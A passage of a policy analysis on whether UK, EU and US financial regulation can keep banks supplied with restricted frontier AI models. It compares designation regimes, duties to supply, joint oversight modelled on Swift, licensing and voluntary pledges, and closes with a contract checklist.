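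The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the earlier example, 3% is almost €1.1 billion, about six times the most it could pay under DORA in six months.

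These powers do little for a bank worried about losing access to a model. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but it can't make a developer offer one there. The Act's duties don't apply to models that are never offered in the EU, so strict enforcement could encourage developers to withhold their models from Europe.

The Commission's power to test models is more useful, because financial supervisors know little about how a model works. The Commission still has to develop the ability to use this power. Crisanto and colleagues report that it plans to set up its own capacity to evaluate AI, including AI's effect on cyber security, in 2027.

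In the United States, Illinois has chosen to rely on audits of AI developers. An outside auditor can check whether a developer follows its rules, but can't order it to supply anyone. An audit's value to a bank depends on its scope. An auditor who examines only safety tests would not notice that the developer had denied access to a clearing house and granted it to a less important competitor.

| Regime | Who it covers | Main powers | Strongest sanction | Can it order continued supply? |
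|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers the Treasury designates | Rules, information, investigations, directions | Ban on serving financial firms | Possibly, but untested |
| DORA | Suppliers the EU authorities designate | Information, inspections, recommendations | Daily penalties, or an order to banks to stop using the service | No |
| Bank Service Company Act (US) | Companies that do certain work for banks | Examination | Orders to the company | Unlikely |
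| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, tests, restriction or withdrawal of a model | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | No |

### Who has been designated so far

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the British list of critical third parties. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four suppliers, which belong to the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Members of Parliament had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

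The EU's first list, published in November 2025, contains 19 suppliers, including cloud companies, data centre operators, telecoms providers and financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* (2025). National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) notes that the number was still 19 in July 2026. No later list appears to have added a specialist AI developer.

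Timing explains part of this. The EU authorities begin with DORA's registers of information, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They collect them each spring, and the entries describe the end of the previous year, so a contract for Mythos Preview signed in April 2026 would first count in 2027.

Some designated companies also develop AI or sell other developers' models, including Mythos Preview. If British regulators treat providing Mythos Preview as one of the systemic services they oversee, they can ask Amazon how it would keep the model running after a data centre failure. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that EU overseers may likewise examine companies further down the supply chain by reviewing how designated suppliers manage their subcontractors.

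Supervising the cloud company would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because Anthropic switched the model off for cloud customers too. A supervisor who wants to influence such a decision needs power over the developer, and perhaps over the government behind it.

### Does a restricted model meet the test?

For operational uses, a regulator can judge a model's importance as it would a cloud service's. A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Firms therefore use outside AI for important work, but the figure covers third-party AI in general, and most of those systems probably do not need a restricted model.

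The importance of a code scanner depends on how long it is unavailable. In the earlier example, a bank could manage without its scanner for up to three months. Losing the scanner for a week would not threaten the financial system, but losing it permanently could, especially if many banks had no replacement. The British test covers this case because the criterion is whether a disruption *could* threaten stability.

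A few developers dominate the supply of restricted models, but the number of customers a developer has can be a misleading measure of its systemic importance, since one clearing house can matter more than hundreds of small lenders. British law accounts for this by making the type of customer a criterion as well as the number.

The third element, substitutability, is an explicit criterion in the EU. In Britain it matters indirectly, since losing an easily replaced supplier is less likely to threaten stability.

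A restricted code scanner is hard to replace but not urgently needed every day. A payments model is urgently needed but easier to replace, so neither makes an overwhelming case for designation on its own. However, the Treasury designates companies rather than products, so it can consider everything a developer sells to the financial sector. OpenAI, the most widely used supplier in the Cambridge survey, might therefore meet the test even if its restricted models alone did not.

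Regulators may consider a company important even if it is not on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that some suppliers missing from the EU's first list could arguably have met the four criteria, and that a global outage on the day it was published showed how much depends on companies further down the chain.

### Refused applicants and defensive tools

Both regimes were designed for suppliers that financial firms already use. A bank that a developer has turned away has no contract and therefore no entry in the register. A developer that restricts its model to fewer banks therefore looks less important in the data, even though more banks are left without the tool.

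Britain's power of direction might offer a way around this. The Act limits regulators' rules to duties connected with services to financial firms, but a direction needs only to advance a regulator's objectives. If a developer already served some British banks and the Treasury had designated it, the Bank of England could argue that directing it to give a clearing house access to its model would protect financial stability. The developer could reply that Parliament wanted to protect existing customers from disruption, not to let regulators choose new ones. That reply is strong enough that a regulator should not rely on winning the case.

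The second difficulty is deciding whether a code scanner supports a critical function, since a bank can keep making payments without it. Under DORA, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously impair a firm's services, finances or compliance with financial law. DORA also requires banks to manage their software flaws. If a bank can't do this fast enough without AI, its scanner arguably supports a critical function.

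This argument will strengthen as supervisors expect faster repairs. Suppose a bank told the ECB in its October action plan that it would use AI scanning to cut repair times from 30 days to five. The bank would then struggle to claim that losing the scanner would make no serious difference.

Reed and colleagues point out that developers often keep what they know about a model's risks confidential. This is a good reason to make developers share information with their customers, although Microsoft, itself a designated supplier, funded the research. It is a much weaker reason to make a developer accept a customer, because the developer has no influence over the systems of a bank it does not serve.

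### A duty to supply on fair terms

Competition law sometimes requires a dominant company to deal with others. In *Bronner*, a 1998 case about a newspaper delivery network, the EU's Court of Justice set a demanding test for this. The service must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate competition from the company that asked, and there must be no objective reason for the refusal. A bank denied access to a model would struggle to meet this test while a second developer sells a similar one. The developer could also cite the danger of misuse to justify the refusal. The case would probably last longer than any one model stays at the frontier.

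Industry-specific rules work faster. EU law requires many payment systems to have objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory access rules. A similar rule for restricted models would require a developer to publish its access criteria and apply them equally to a large American bank and a small Portuguese one, though it would not guarantee anyone access.

Authorities can also force a company to continue a service. The *Financial Services Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021) cover the "mandatory administration" of critical benchmarks, figures such as interest rates that many contracts use. The FCA used powers of this kind to keep some versions of the LIBOR interest rate going after 2021, the last of them until September 2024. This gave borrowers and lenders time to change their contracts.

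LIBOR was much easier to preserve than an AI model would be. Its administrator was in London, publishing a number each day cost little, and nobody could use the number to hack a bank. A developer would have to reserve expensive computers for its old model and keep monitoring it for misuse.

A shorter duty would be more realistic. It could require a developer to give existing customers 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model, unless the developer found misuse or a serious danger, or a government ordered it to stop. This would not expose the developer to any new customers. Sixty days would also be enough to finish vetting for another restricted scanner and to replace the payments model in the earlier example, which took ten days.

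### Joint oversight, as with Swift

Central banks already oversee one private company on which finance worldwide depends. Swift, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 institutions. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight, joined by the other central banks of the G10, a group of large economies. They set expectations for Swift's security and resilience, question its managers, and share what they learn with a wider group of central banks.

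The central banks that oversee Swift have relied mainly on persuasion. This works partly because Swift is owned by the banks that use it, many of which central banks supervise. Anthropic is owned by investors who have less reason to listen to a central bank. A joint group of supervisors would still have some influence, because its members oversee many of Anthropic's customers and could ask them all the same questions.

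Swift also shows the limits of such oversight. In March 2022 the EU ordered it to disconnect seven Russian banks. Central bank oversight did not prevent this and was never meant to. But the order named the banks and gave ten days' notice, and Swift's other customers stayed connected. Anthropic, by contrast, had about 90 minutes' notice in June 2026 and cut off every customer.

*Inter-Bank Payment Systems* (2014), part of Britain's Banking Act 2009, lets the Bank of England require the operator of a recognised payment system to change its rules, or to seek approval before changing them. A similar power over access programmes would let an authority review new entry or withdrawal terms before they affected hundreds of banks.

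Central banks could begin with Swift rather than the whole developer. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the *Financial Times*, list Swift among the organisations that received Mythos. Swift's overseers could already ask what it uses the model for and how it would manage without it. They could then ask Anthropic the same questions about other shared payment companies. This would be a useful trial of joint oversight and would not require any new law.

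### Licences and statutory limits

A licensing system would let a government set conditions before a developer releases a model, such as published entry criteria, 60 days' notice and equal terms for applicants from allied countries. Executive Order 14409 avoids mandatory licences and relies on cooperation.

A licence also lets the government stop the service, as June's export controls showed. A licensing law would make access more reliable only if it limited when and how officials could withdraw the licence.

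Anthropic accepts part of this idea. It said in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic isn't neutral, because it was criticising an order against itself, but a bank that relies on the model would benefit from the same protections.

The British rules on directions are a possible template. A regulator can make a direction take effect immediately only if it reasonably considers this necessary. The regulator must give details and reasons in writing, consider the company's response, and tell the company how to challenge the direction before a tribunal. The order that Anthropic received in June gave no details of the security concern. A similar procedure for AI models could let the developer respond to the reasons while keeping most of them from the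 public.

### Voluntary pledges

Developers can make promises much faster than governments can pass laws. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would too. Later that month six technology companies, including both developers, signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as a plan for the industry to police itself. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

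If a developer pledges to let an evaluator work inside the company, the evaluator could learn about a stolen account or a weakened model long before a bank supervisor does. The evaluator's findings can also be useful to a bank in Seoul as well as one in New York. But a bank normally can't enforce a promise the developer made to the White House or the public, so it should try to write the most important promises into its own contract.

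Nagaraj and Lee give a reason to doubt that voluntary measures will be enough. In their model, everyone who shares an AI system invests too little in preventing an attack on it, because others bear part of the damage. They underinvest more when the damage can spread further. Outside evaluators would not remove the shared dependence on one model, so authorities could address that separately, for instance by asking the largest payment companies not to all use the same model as their only scanner.

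| Remedy | Keeps access going? | Widens access? | Makes the developer explain? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Possibly in Britain | Doubtful | Yes | Slow, and starts from existing customers |
| Duty to supply | Yes, within its limits | Yes, if it covers new applicants | Yes | Can force a developer to take risks |
| Joint oversight | Only through persuasion | Only through persuasion | Usually | A government can override it |
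| Licensing | Only if the licence requires it | Only if the licence requires it | Yes | Officials can also cut off access |
| Voluntary pledges | Only if the developer promises this | Only if the developer promises this | In part | The developer can change its mind |

It would be sensible to designate the developers whose services meet the test first, then add a short statutory duty to give notice, and let published criteria determine wider access. Developers should rarely be forced to give a particular organisation access, and the best candidates would be shared suppliers such as clearing houses.

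### Misuse, innovation and jurisdiction

Developers have good reason to resist any duty that stops them from closing an account. If criminals stole a bank engineer's login and the developer had to give 60 days' notice without exception, the criminals could use the model for two months after the developer noticed. The developer must be able to suspend access as soon as it finds misuse. To prevent abuse of this exception, it could send its reasons to the bank's supervisor within a day and restore access once the bank has secured the account.

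Supervision also costs money and may delay new models. In June Anthropic argued that recalling models because of narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That argument is strongest against a government that demands perfect safeguards. It has little force against a requirement to publish entry criteria or warn customers, which would not stop a release. Fixed costs would burden a small developer more than they would OpenAI, but small developers should not be designated until many important firms rely on them. The Treasury expects the total number of designations to stay small.

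A more serious risk is that developers will offer new models later in Europe, or not at all. Authorities could test for this by recording when European and American banks first get each new model. If the gap widened for developers after they were designated, but not for similar undesignated developers, the rules would probably be part of the cause.

The hardest objection concerns jurisdiction. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, although the DORA list includes some European subsidiaries. DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object. A bank may use a designated foreign supplier only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. European officials can question the subsidiary, but it can't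 supply a model that its American parent has to switch off.

If Britain had designated Anthropic before June and directed it to keep serving British banks to protect the financial system, British law would have protected the company from damages claims for complying. It would not have protected Anthropic from prosecution in the United States, where a wilful breach of export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the American order and accepted British criticism.

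Only the United States could have prevented that conflict. It could agree with allied countries to give critical infrastructure operators a short notice period, or to let them keep using a model under supervision while officials investigate. In late August the FSB called for steps to support safe and responsible model releases worldwide. Finance ministries could begin with the narrower question of how much warning a clearing house in an allied country should get.

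### A checklist for an access arrangement

A risk officer can use the following questions before signing a contract, and a supervisor can use them to compare developers. The last column shows what firms could rely on in December 2026. "Required" means a law already applies, "promised" means the developer can change the term, and "absent" means no general rule or promise exists.

| Item | What to ask | Status |
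|---|---|---|
| Published entry criteria | Can an applicant read the rules and learn why it was refused? | Promised in part, as both developers publish requirements. Absent for the US government's list of trusted partners |
| Notice before withdrawal | How many days does the firm have, and what are the exceptions? | Required in EU financial firms' contracts, but no minimum number of days. Absent for sudden government orders |
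| Incident notice | Will the developer tell the firm about a break-in, a bypass or a change in performance? | Required in EU finance for serious threats to a critical service. Required of designated suppliers in Britain. Mostly absent elsewhere |
| Disclosure deadlines | When will the developer report a flaw and publish it? | Promised by Anthropic for its own findings. Usually absent at OpenAI |
| Logs and audit | Can the firm reconstruct what the model did and inspect the supplier's controls? | Audit rights required in EU finance for critical functions. Outside audits promised in the White House accord. Long-term logs generally absent |
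| Equal treatment | Do similar applicants get the same terms, wherever they are? | Absent, apart from general competition law |
| Supervisors' access | Can an authority examine the developer and test the model? | Testing by the Commission required for general-purpose models on the EU market. A financial supervisor's right to use the model is absent |

The British entry on incident notice comes from a statement by the three regulators, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). Under that statement, designated suppliers must communicate openly and promptly with regulators and customers, particularly during major incidents. A British bank can't yet rely on this for a restricted model because the Treasury has not designated either developer.

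The protections in EU finance do not cover other sectors. A German water company that uses the same model as a bank has to negotiate its own audit rights and warnings, even if more people depend on its service.
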